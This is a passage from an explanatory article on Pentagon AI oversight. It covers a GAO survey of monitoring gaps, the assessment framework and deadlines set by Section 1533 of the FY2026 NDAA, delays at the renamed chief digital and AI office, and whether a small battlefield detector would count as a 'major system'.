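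It is uncertain how much monitoring American projects will get. GAO surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, and six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, according to KJZZ. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. But monitoring is easier to arrange before deployment because the software has to save the right records.

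### The framework required by section 1533

Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires a team from across the Pentagon to create a common way of assessing AI models. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) calls for performance standards, test procedures, documentation and time periods for validating models. The team must also match the level of assessment to the risk of each use, which could justify stricter tests for a lane map than for a program that schedules fuel.

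The law set a deadline of 1 June 2026 for creating the team. The Pentagon must name organisations to lead on different uses of AI by 1 January 2027, and the team must finish the framework by 1 June 2027. The Pentagon then has until 1 January 2028 to assess all its major AI systems. It must brief Congress within 30 days of completing each step.

Six months after the first deadline, there is no clear public sign that the team exists, though the Pentagon may have created it without an announcement. The team's designated head is the chief digital and AI officer, whose office the Pentagon has since renamed the Super Intelligence Office. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, existing programmes will continue under the new name.

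That office was already behind on related work. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that GAO found 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan incomplete in April. A council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department told GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during the gap. The same department is also pressing for speed. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* discusses the new law alongside Defense Secretary Hegseth's January memo, which includes a 30-day requirement for "AI Model Parity".

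Even a finished framework might not lead to an assessment of the platoon's detector. The law defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year in the department, among other conditions, and excludes systems still in research or testing. If every soldier who sees the lane map is a user, 17 platoons of 30 would meet the threshold. If only the engineers who operate the software count, a detector could guide thousands of soldiers and still fall below it. The team could still apply its general guidelines to smaller systems, but the 2028 deadline would not apply to those systems.
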